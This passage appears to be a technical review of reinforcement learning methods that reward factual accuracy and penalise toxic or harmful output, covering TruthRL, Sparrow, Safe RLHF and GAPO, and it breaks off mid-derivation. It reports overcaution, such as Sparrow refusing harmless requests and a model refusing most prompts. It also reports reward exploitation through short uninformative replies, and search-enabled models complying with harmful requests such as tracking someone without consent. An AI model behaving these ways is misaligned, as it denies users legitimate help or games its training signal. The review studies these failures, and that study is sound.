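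The comparison with VeriScore may not be entirely fair. Chen and colleagues apparently used VeriScore without the detail and relevance terms that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds to prevent superficial replies. They also describe a rule that stops training once any general test falls by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model ended 23% below its starting point on AlpacaEval, so the rule can't have protected it. For Binary RAR, the rule used the same tests that were later used to show that the model had kept its skills, which makes its good scores less surprising.

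Binary RAR also has a gap, because it penalises contradicted claims but not unsupported ones. An invented description of Storyhouse would probably earn the full reward, since no web page is likely to contradict claims about a shop that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues discarded requests for which they found fewer than three documents, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Their test on long replies counted unsupported claims as errors, and errors still fell sharply, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited the gap much.

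### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can also cause hallucination. To improve a model's reasoning, developers often train it on math problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then receives an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" receives 0. The expected reward for guessing is therefore at least as high as for abstaining, however unsure the model is.

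In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them questions that have no answer. In one problem, someone erases a number from a series of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the model is asked which number is missing. The researchers had deleted a condition needed to solve it. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

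Every prompt told the model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, but all four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Song and colleagues call this decline the hallucination tax. They also call abstention "refusal", but their tests don't involve harmful requests.

As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training first, then that of training with the unanswerable problems.

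| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Correct on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The remedy worked on the three larger models and slightly reduced their accuracy. The smallest model did not abstain reliably until the share reached 30%. On 40 harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points.

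The results in the second column do not establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. All the factual questions in the test were unanswerable, such as where all aliens live, and all the answerable questions were mathematical or scientific problems. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would therefore score 100%. The test does not show whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 99%, would still answer a simple factual question such as what the capital of France is.

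A model can also reach a correct answer through invented reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a reward that adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to the score for the answer, so a correct answer earns less after false steps than after true ones.

### Rewarding abstention above error

Song and colleagues needed to know in advance which problems were unanswerable. That is difficult for ordinary factual questions, because one model may know what another doesn't. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a three-valued reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compare it with a two-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention.

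The training uses GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that reply.

Suppose the model abstains once and gives three wrong answers. The two-valued reward scores all four replies −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward scores the abstention 0 and each wrong answer −1, so the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training therefore makes "I don't know" more likely and the three wrong answers less likely.

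The same calculation for other groups shows why a two-valued reward gradually eliminates abstention:

| Four replies to one question | Advantage of abstaining, two values | Advantage of abstaining, three values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 3 correct, 1 abstention | −1.73 | −1.73 |

A two-valued reward never encourages abstention, and it discourages abstention whenever at least one reply in the group is correct, even by luck. A three-valued reward encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model usually gets right.

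If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering gives an average reward of p − (1−p) = 2p − 1, and abstaining gives 0. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy is therefore to answer when p is above 50%.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three similar datasets. The table gives averages over all four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory. For R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught the model to reply "I don't know" if none was right.

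| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GRPO, three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-valued reward taught the model to answer everything, which produced more correct answers but also more wrong ones. TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half and correct answers by about one in 30. R-Tuning led to almost as many abstentions but far fewer correct answers, so it must have taught the model to abstain on many questions it could have answered.

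When the same model could read retrieved documents, TruthRL cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised its correct ones from 37.7% to 44.4%. The two-valued reward again produced more correct answers (52.2%), but also more wrong ones (47.7%). The results don't seem to depend on the choice of grader, because TruthRL's error rate on CRAG was between 18% and 20% with each of three different language models grading the answers.

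The value of 0 for abstention is a choice. If abstaining earns a instead, answering pays only when p is above (1+a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if p is above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

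They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their test score, correct answers minus wrong ones, uses the same three values as that reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for a wrong answer. If the test instead gives half a point for an abstention, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A chatbot that answers questions about drug doses should abstain more readily than one that answers trivia questions.

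### Shorter replies and lost answers

A higher share of correct claims can hide a loss of useful content. RLFH made Qwen2.5 7B more accurate on biographies, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%. Llama 3.1 8B kept its details when it checked its own facts. When DeepSeek-V2-Lite checked them instead, the number of correct facts per biography fell from 17.6 to 5.7, even though the share of facts that were correct rose from 48.7% to 52.0%.

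Binary RAR did better in this respect. It cut Qwen3-8B's claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the lost claims were false. This result depends on the KL penalty. In one experiment with β at 0.001, Chen and colleagues found that the model wrote very short, uninformative replies, which rarely contain anything to contradict. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The right setting probably differs between models, since the 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiment used 0.001.

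Abstention has a similar drawback. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of general facts. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, and correct ones from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, the model was right on 20.6% of the questions, slightly more than before training, so the drop in correct answers didn't come from lost knowledge. Based on these figures, it would probably have got only about one in 20 of the skipped questions right.

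Supervised training on "I don't know" can make a model abstain on questions it could have answered. When Wei and colleagues gave school maths problems to a Llama model trained with R-Tuning on factual questions, it abstained on 91% of them and solved 2.4%, although the original model had solved 83%. With TruthRL, the model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. This is good evidence that rewarding correct answers while giving abstention a neutral score prevents the most extreme over-abstention. However, TruthRL can still reduce the number of correct answers. On MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that require several steps, the share that Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly from memory fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, so many users would accept the exchange.

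### Insults and harmful requests

The main experiments with the blended reward, RLFH, Binary RAR and TruthRL did not test the trained models for toxic output or on harmful requests, and neither did the study of the hallucination tax. Chen and colleagues ran ten tests of other abilities, covering instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming but not safety. Similarly, nobody in the research on toxicity checked whether the replies were true.

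The reward formulas allow some predictions about toxic output. A model that explains fractions correctly and then calls the user stupid would get +1 from TruthRL, because the reward depends only on the answer. If a user asks how to make a poison, the model can either give accurate instructions or refuse. Binary RAR gives both replies 1, since a refusal contains nothing for the documents to contradict, so it doesn't push the model toward either reply. TruthRL gives the accurate instructions +1 and the refusal 0 at best. The VeriScore reward gives a refusal nothing for precision or detail, because a refusal makes no factual claims, while the accurate instructions score well on both.

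Training on these last two rewards would therefore favour complying with harmful requests if the training prompts included them. TruthRL's training questions are about ordinary facts, so any effect on safety would have to come from generalisation. The model might become more willing to answer any question it can answer correctly, or learning to say "I don't know" might make it more likely to decline requests in general.

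## Sparrow: one dialogue model trained on both goals

DeepMind's Sparrow was an early attempt to train one dialogue model against both toxic output and hallucination in a single run of reinforcement learning. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes a model that searches Google for evidence and has to follow written rules against insults, threats and other harms. DeepMind did not release Sparrow publicly, and current models far surpass Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model it started from. Sparrow is still useful to study because the researchers published the rules, the reward formula and many examples of failure.

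### Rules and evidence

Sparrow had 23 rules. Seven forbade stereotypes, threats, insults and similar language, and four forbade the model from pretending to be human, for example by claiming to have a body. Another seven concerned misinformation and banned obviously false statements, conspiracy theories and medical advice, among other things. The last five were a general ban on harmful statements and four rules about being helpful, such as staying on topic.

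The specific rules barely cover compliance with harmful requests. In 566 conversations, participants tried to get the model to make harmful statements of any kind. At least 19 of these conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered, and five of those included advice on killing or poisoning people.

To collect training data, DeepMind gave paid participants one rule at a time and asked them to get the model to break it. The participants then judged whether they had succeeded. This adversarial probing produced 14,576 conversations. Asking about specific rules made people agree with each other more often. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule, and 0.37 on whether it broke the general ban on harm.

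Sparrow can write a search query before it replies, to reduce hallucination. A program sends the query to Google and gives the model an excerpt of up to 500 characters from a web page. Human raters saw the excerpt next to the reply, so they could check a claim without doing their own research. They usually compared four replies, two with evidence and two without. For each reply with evidence, they judged whether it was plausible and whether the excerpt supported it, then chose the best of the four.

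### Two reward models

The first reward model, the preference model, learns from the raters' choices. Its training minimises a combined error:

α · (error in predicting "supported and plausible") + (1−α) · (error in predicting the preferred reply) + a small correction that keeps scores centred on zero

The first term trains the network to recognize well-supported replies. But the dialogue model's reward includes only the preference score, not the network's prediction of support. Evidence therefore raises the reward only to the extent that the preference model predicts people will prefer the reply because of it.

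The second reward model, the rule model, takes as input a conversation and a question asking whether Sparrow followed a given rule. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes". One network handles all the rules because the text of the rule is part of its input. When Glaese and colleagues trained such a model and a general safety classifier on the same conversations, the rule model was better at detecting violations.

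Sparrow's two reward models don't match the two goals. The preference score mixes factual support with relevance, tone and whatever else raters like, while the rule scores cover both insults and some kinds of false statement. Because Sparrow had no separate rewards for truth and inoffensive language, its results can't show exactly how much of one must be given up to improve the other.

### The training run

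Sparrow trained on conversations that it partly wrote itself, a method called self-play:

1. The program draws an unfinished conversation from a collection. At first, this holds questions from a dataset, conversations with people (some of them hostile), and hostile questions that Chinchilla wrote.
2. Sparrow writes the next message, playing the user, the assistant or the author of a search query.
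3. The reward models score the message. The assistant's replies receive both preference and rule scores, and other messages receive only a preference score.
4. An algorithm called advantage actor-critic (A2C) updates the model.
5. If the message scores well enough, the program adds the extended conversation to the collection, up to a limit of 12 messages.

A2C works much like PPO, but without the limit on the size of each update. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.2.

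The reward for a reply by the assistant is

R = P̃ + (1/n) · (R̃₁ + R̃₂ + … + R̃ₙ) − penalties for length and bad formatting

P̃ is the preference score, R̃ᵢ is the score for rule i, and n is the number of rules. The tildes mean that the program subtracts each score's running average and divides by its standard deviation, so that a score with a wider range doesn't dominate the sum. Because the scores are added, a reply that people would like very much can still earn a high total even if it breaks a rule.

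After training, Sparrow also chooses among several replies, which is called reranking. It writes four replies without searching. It then writes two search queries, takes two results for each, and writes one reply per result. The user sees the reply with the highest value of

e^P / (e^P + e^P̄) × (R₁ · R₂ · … · Rₙ)^(1/n)

The first factor estimates the probability that people would prefer this reply to one with the average preference score, P̄. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule, which one clear violation lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Suppose a reply scores 0.95 on 22 rules and 0.01 on the rule against insults. The ordinary average is 0.91, but the geometric mean is 0.78.

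Even so, the formula can favor an insulting reply. If that reply has a preference score two points above average, its first factor is 0.88 and its total is 0.69. A harmless reply with an average preference score and 0.95 on every rule has a total of only 0.48, so Sparrow would show the insult. Whether this happens in practice depends on how often the preference model gives insulting replies high scores.

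### Results

Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be both supported and plausible. The comparison figure is 61%, for a version of Chinchilla that had a prompt with sample dialogue but no further training, and that had to search before every reply. This difference of 17 points doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two systems also differ in other ways. Results for intermediate versions are more informative:

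| Training | Without choosing among eight replies | Best of eight replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, searches every time | 61% | – |
| Prompt only, chooses when to search | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, chooses when to search | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning (Sparrow) | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

With eight replies to choose from, the supervised fine-tuned model came within two points of Sparrow, and the margins of error are two to three points. Reinforcement learning therefore added little or nothing to factual support beyond supervised training and reranking. The prompted model's score of 70% also overstates how well it did, because it gave evidence for only 70% of the replies that needed it, compared with 84% for Sparrow.

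A supported reply can still be false. When someone asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, Sparrow answered that they burn them down and cited a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. In another conversation, it found a page that rated the speed of swimming at 7.88 out of 10 and told the user that many people have swum 100 metres in 7.88 seconds.

To check correctness directly, some of the researchers graded 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted Chinchilla that had no search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies fully true, compared with 44% of Chinchilla's, and about 80% of Sparrow's at least mostly true. This is decent evidence that the whole system hallucinated less, but it doesn't separate the effects of search and training. The people in these conversations also weren't trying to trick the model.

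Under adversarial probing, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for prompted Chinchilla. Only seven of the 18 rules in the test concern offensive or prejudiced language, so this figure is not a measure of toxic output. In the rule model's training data, 41% of ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions recorded a violation, compared with 14% for the rule against insults. Much of the overall improvement may therefore come from the model no longer claiming to have feelings or a body.

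The rules also produced some unnecessary refusals. When a user asked what the lines on your palm mean, Sparrow replied that it was not a human and had no body. When asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, it said it was not creative and could only answer questions.

### What the rules and hostile prompts changed

Glaese and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to find out which parts of the training reduced rule violations. They trained four models without search or reranking, two on the preference reward alone and two on the combined reward. Only one model in each pair trained with hostile conversations.

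The model trained only on preferences, without hostile conversations, was much more popular with raters than prompted Chinchilla but broke more rules. This could be because raters comparing two answers to an ordinary question reward the more willing and detailed one, and a model that learns to be willing also goes along with hostile users. Anthropic had found a similar tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

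Adding the rule reward and adding the hostile conversations each reduced violations. The hostile conversations helped even when the reward was unchanged, probably because a model can't learn to answer insults or trick questions that never appear in its training. The model trained with both broke the fewest rules, and people still preferred it to prompted Chinchilla by a wide margin.

This experiment shows a conflict between pleasing raters and following the rules. None of the four models used evidence, so the experiment can't show whether factual support also conflicts with the rules.

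### When search works against the rules

The more direct evidence comes from the rules on which the full system failed. Sparrow was no better than the comparison models at resisting attempts to make it use stereotypes, microaggressions or insults, or give medical or legal advice. One explanation from Glaese and colleagues is that Sparrow often found convincing search results that supported medical or financial advice, and even stereotypes. They had excluded Reddit, but not web forums in general.

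In one conversation, a participant insisted that women can't park cars. Sparrow had deflected several similar remarks, but this time it found an article and replied that, according to researchers, men are "officially better at parking cars than women". The participant judged that the reply probably broke the targeted rule. In another conversation, a participant asked how to sue someone over a slap, and Sparrow used a legal website to explain that this would be battery. The participant judged that the reply definitely broke the rule against legal advice.

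Both replies agree with their excerpts, so a rater could call them supported and plausible. In such cases, a reward for support and a reward for following the rules favour different replies. The legal reply may well be accurate, but the rule forbids it. The claim about parking, however, came from a clickbait article that Sparrow quoted out of context. A better check of the source would make that reply both more truthful and less offensive, so in that case the rule conflicts with faithfulness to a bad source.

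Insults don't require evidence, so search can't easily explain the failure on them. Glaese and colleagues suggest that scarce data also played a part. To protect participants' well-being, they collected fewer examples for some rules. The rule against insults had 562 ratings and the rule against stereotypes had 546, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

This explanation is also incomplete. The rules against threats and sexual aggression had only 517 and 284 ratings, yet neither is on the list of failures. The bans on medical and legal advice are on the list, although each had more than 1,000 ratings. A third suggested explanation is that many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke them. All three explanations are hypotheses, and more than one could be right.

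### Harmful replies from later search models

More recently, *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of search on harm directly by comparing language models with and without access to search. In one example, a user asks how to track someone's location without consent. A model without search refuses, but a model whose task is to find and cite sources may retrieve court cases about stalking and summarise the methods they describe. This is harmful compliance rather than toxic wording, and the study doesn't measure insults separately.

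The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. A second language model judged whether its replies to two sets of harmful requests, RRB and StrongREJECT, were unsafe. For HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Unsafe replies, RRB | Unsafe replies, StrongREJECT | Correct on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.7% |
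| Search | 29.1% | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| Search, PPO for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| Search, GRPO for correct answers | 23.0% | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| Search, PPO for correct answers and safety | 2.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% |

Search made the model more accurate and less safe. Rewarding correct answers with PPO increased both effects, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that training for usefulness intensifies the risk. Their GRPO results don't fit this conclusion, because GRPO also rewarded correct answers but made the model slightly more accurate than PPO did and safer than the untrained search model. The harm from search also varied by model. Qwen2.5-14B gave about as many unsafe replies with search as without it, whereas search raised a Mistral model's rate of unsafe replies on StrongREJECT from 1.9% to 11.2%.

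Removing unsafe documents from the search results barely helped, lowering the share of unsafe replies to RRB from 32.4% to 31.7% in the PPO model. Giving a model the task of searching and reporting seems to weaken its refusals even when the documents are harmless. The content of the sources probably mattered more for Sparrow because it searched the open web, where stereotypes and bad advice are easier to find than on Wikipedia.

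The last row of the table shows a remedy. Zhan and colleagues mixed 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 harmful requests. A correct answer to a factual question earned 1 point. For a harmful request, an unsafe reply lost 1.5 points, and a safe one earned between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it was. The model also received a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one. Of the replies to RRB, 2.2% were unsafe when the reward included query scores, compared with 8.9% when it didn't.

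This is good evidence that a model can keep its accuracy on ordinary questions while learning to handle harmful ones safely. Part of the improvement comes from searching less, since the model went from searching on 73% of RRB requests to 22%. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B improved less and still gave unsafe replies to 14% of those requests. Zhan and colleagues didn't check whether the safe replies to harmful requests were true, so some may contain hallucinations.

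### Bias and lost abstention

Sparrow's rules apply to single replies, and a model can follow them while still showing a bias across many replies. Glaese and colleagues tested for this with BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions are ambiguous because they leave out the information needed to answer them. One might describe an old man and a young man in a phone shop and ask which of them is bad with technology, and the right answer would be "I don't know".

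On ambiguous questions, reinforcement learning raised the average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, and the score rose in 10 of 11 categories. Accuracy, which here means the share of correct abstentions, fell from 87% to 65%. The bias score is the product of two numbers:

bias = (share of questions on which the model doesn't abstain) × (lean toward the stereotype)

The lean is +1 if every answer follows the stereotype, −1 if every answer contradicts it, and 0 if the two are equally common. Dividing the bias scores by the shares gives a lean of about 0.38 before training (0.05/0.13) and 0.29 after (0.10/0.35). These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that the bias score rose because the model gave many more answers where it should have given none, not because its answers became more prejudiced.

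A definite answer to an ambiguous question counts as a hallucination here because nothing in the text supports it. If the answer follows a stereotype, it is also biased, even if its wording isn't offensive. Hallucination and bias therefore rose together on this test, and a model that abstained more would have done better on both. A likely cause is that raters prefer definite answers to "I don't know", but the experiment doesn't establish this. The test was also somewhat artificial, because prompted Chinchilla abstained on every BBQ question until the researchers added five solved examples to the prompt.

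Other tests showed no loss of truthfulness. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model did better after reinforcement learning than prompted Chinchilla, even without search. Sparrow also did about as well as GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answers single questions with quotations and has no rules against harm. Raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's supported and plausible, with a margin of error of about 7 points for each. If the rules had greatly reduced the share of supported and plausible answers, this comparison would probably have shown it, but it could have missed a small reduction.

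### LaMDA, a system without reinforcement learning

Google had pursued similar goals a few months earlier using supervised fine-tuning and filtering, without a reward or reinforcement learning. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting family of dialogue models, which have up to 137 billion parameters.

For safety, people labelled replies from 8,000 conversations, and LaMDA learned to predict these labels. To answer a user, it generates several replies, discards those with a predicted safety score below a threshold, and ranks the rest by quality. Being interesting can't offset a low safety score, as it could under Sparrow's formula. But the filter depends on how well the model predicts the labels.

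To give LaMDA's statements factual support, people used a search tool to check and rewrite them, and the model learned to imitate this process. In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. LaMDA then searched, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a remark about her work in Japanese flower arrangement and a link to a museum.

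Known sources supported 73.2% of the largest model's replies that made claims about the world. This figure can't be compared with Sparrow's 78%, which covers only replies that came with evidence. Thoppilan and colleagues argue that adding evidence to a finished draft improves factual support without losing the safety gains. However, they say the safety filter runs before the search, so it might miss harmful material that the search adds. They also combined all their safety objectives into a single score, which could hide an increase in stereotypes if other kinds of unsafe reply became rarer.

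## Combining two rewards, and when raising one lowers the other

Reinforcement learning makes each reply more or less probable according to a single number. A developer who scores replies separately for truth and for offensive wording must therefore combine the two scores into one, which is called scalarization. Sparrow's training added normalised scores. Researchers have since tried adjustable penalties, balanced gradients and separate rewards for parts of a reply. None of these methods can guarantee that both scores rise, because the result also depends on which replies the model already writes.

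### Fixed weights

The simplest method multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

s = w_f · f + w_h · h

Here f is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one, and h is 1 for clean wording and 0 for offensive wording. With weights of 0.5 each, a correct insult and a polite falsehood both get a combined reward of 0.5, so training favours neither. The right weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If one score runs from 0 to 1 and the other from −20 to 20, the second almost entirely determines the combined reward under equal weights.

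*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined a reward for helpful replies with a penalty for harmful ones, and tested seven fixed weights for the penalty between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 and above made replies less harmful but also less helpful, and weights of 0.5 and below did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but still gave worse results than the paper's own method, which changes the weight during training.

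### A limit on harm with an adjustable penalty

Dai and colleagues' method maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit, which requires people to judge the two separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so a labeller who has to pick one better reply must decide how to trade the two off. Labellers agreed with each other 62% of the time when they gave a single verdict, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged these separately.

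The helpfulness judgments train an ordinary reward model, R. The safety judgments train a cost model, C, which gives harmful replies a score above zero and safe ones a score below zero. It covers 14 categories of harm in one number, so it doesn't separate offensive wording from compliance with harmful requests. Training then maximises, in the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025),

E[R − λ·(C − d)]

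where d is the limit on the average cost and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The KL penalty applies as usual. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The program keeps a running average of the cost of recent replies. If the average is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, changes the logarithm of λ by an amount proportional to λ times the excess cost.
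2. PPO updates the policy with the current λ. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a dataset for this kind of training, divides the whole objective by 1+λ to keep its size stable.

After this division, helpfulness has a weight of 1/(1+λ) and harm a weight of λ/(1+λ). With λ at 1 the two count equally, and with λ at 4 harm has 80% of the weight. The method is therefore still a weighted sum, with weights that change as λ changes.

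Dai and colleagues applied it to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. The share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the final model much more helpful than the original. These gains can't all be attributed to the adjustable penalty, because the researchers also collected new preference data for each round and added new hostile prompts from the second round on.

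The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost below zero, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. The average can be below zero even when some replies are well above it. For example, nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8.

A later experiment suggests that this matters in practice. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward and cost models to train a version of Mistral-7B. Before training, its average cost was already −1.78, although the cost model rated 31% of its replies as harmful. Safe RLHF made this model more helpful but left the share of harmful replies at 32%. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell quickly because the model nearly met the limit from the start.

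Several newer methods use stricter limits. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. A stricter limit doesn't remove the second weakness, which is that λ reacts only after the cost has changed. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that such methods often satisfy their limits only weakly or oscillate around them.

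### Balancing the gradients

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a reward fastest. Each reward has its own gradient, and a developer can combine the gradients instead of the scores. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds weights that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. A small step along this gradient improves both rewards, unless its length is zero, in which case no small step improves both.

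A drawback of MGDA is that when one goal is nearly complete, it gives no priority to the goal that still needs work. Suppose harmlessness is almost as good as it can get and has a gradient of length 1, while helpfulness has a gradient of length 10 at a right angle to it. The shortest combination gives harmlessness a weight of 100/101 and helpfulness a weight of 1/101, so both rewards improve at the same rate.

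Li and colleagues address this with a method called GAPO. Its basic form divides each gradient by its length before finding the shortest combination. In the example, the two weights become equal and helpfulness improves ten times as fast as harmlessness. A variant (p = 2) divides by the square of the length, which favours the longer gradient even more. The table shows their results for Mistral-7B on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

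| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.3 | 69% |
| PPO for helpfulness only | 9.5 | 39% |
| PPO for harmlessness only | −7.2 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.0 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.3 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.5 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.7 | 82% |

The model trained only for harmlessness got its 99% by refusing to answer most prompts. GAPO improved both scores, but 16% of replies were still harmful, and the model was less helpful than one trained only for helpfulness. The same models supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so the scores may be too high for all the trained models. GPT-4o also judged GAPO with p = 1 better than Safe RLHF on a smaller set of prompts.

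The method is guaranteed to improve both rewards only when it takes small steps along exact gradients. In practice, training estimates the gradients from a sample of replies, and Li and colleagues computed them only for the model's last layer to save memory. The method can also stop at a point where no small step improves both rewards, even if a much better model exists further away. A related technique, gradient projection, removes the part of an update that would weaken refusals.

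### Separate rewards for parts of a reply

The methods described so far give a reply one score per goal. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, also located each fault within the reply. In their example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, and the model answers that it takes longer, then explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. This answer gets a single preference score of −0.35. With separate rewards, the first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, and the second gets +0.3 and +0.5. A final +0.3 rewards completeness.

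The reward for token t is

r_t = Σ w_k · R_k(segment that ends at t) − β · log(new probability of the token / starting probability)

The sum runs over the reward models k, and each model contributes only at tokens where one of its segments ends. A segment is part of a sentence for the relevance model, a whole sentence for factuality, and the whole reply for completeness.

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 against toxicity. The reward for each sentence was the drop in Perspective's toxicity score after that sentence was added. Apart from a constant, these rewards add up to the same total as a single reward for the finished text, so the two methods differ only in where the reward is given. Expected maximum toxicity over four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also reduced fluency less. But Perspective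 supplied both the reward and the test score.

The second experiment trained a different model, T5-large, to answer questions from supplied passages. It used rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, and here the goals competed. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance:

| Weight on relevance | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
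| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Giving relevance more weight made the model answer directly and quote less from the passages. Its replies became shorter and contained more factual errors. When the researchers removed the factuality reward and kept only the other two, the model hallucinated more than it had before any reinforcement learning, and the share of factual sentences fell from 73.5% to 64.0%.

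Rewarding each sentence separately helps when the faults are in different sentences. If a model explains a fraction correctly and then insults the user in a new sentence, the program can reward the first sentence and penalise the second. But if the insult is in the same sentence as the explanation, both rewards fall on the same token and the program adds them up again.

### The covariance law

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a general account of when training on a combined score lowers one of the rewards in it. For a small update, a reward rises if it covaries positively with the combined score over the policy's own replies, meaning that replies with above-average combined scores also tend to be above average on that reward.

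The derivation takes four steps. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the current probability of reply y, s(y) its combined score, and r(y) one of its two rewards.

1. An ideal update of size η multiplies each probability by e^(η·s(y)) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is the same formula as for the best policy under a KL penalty, with η in place of 1/β.
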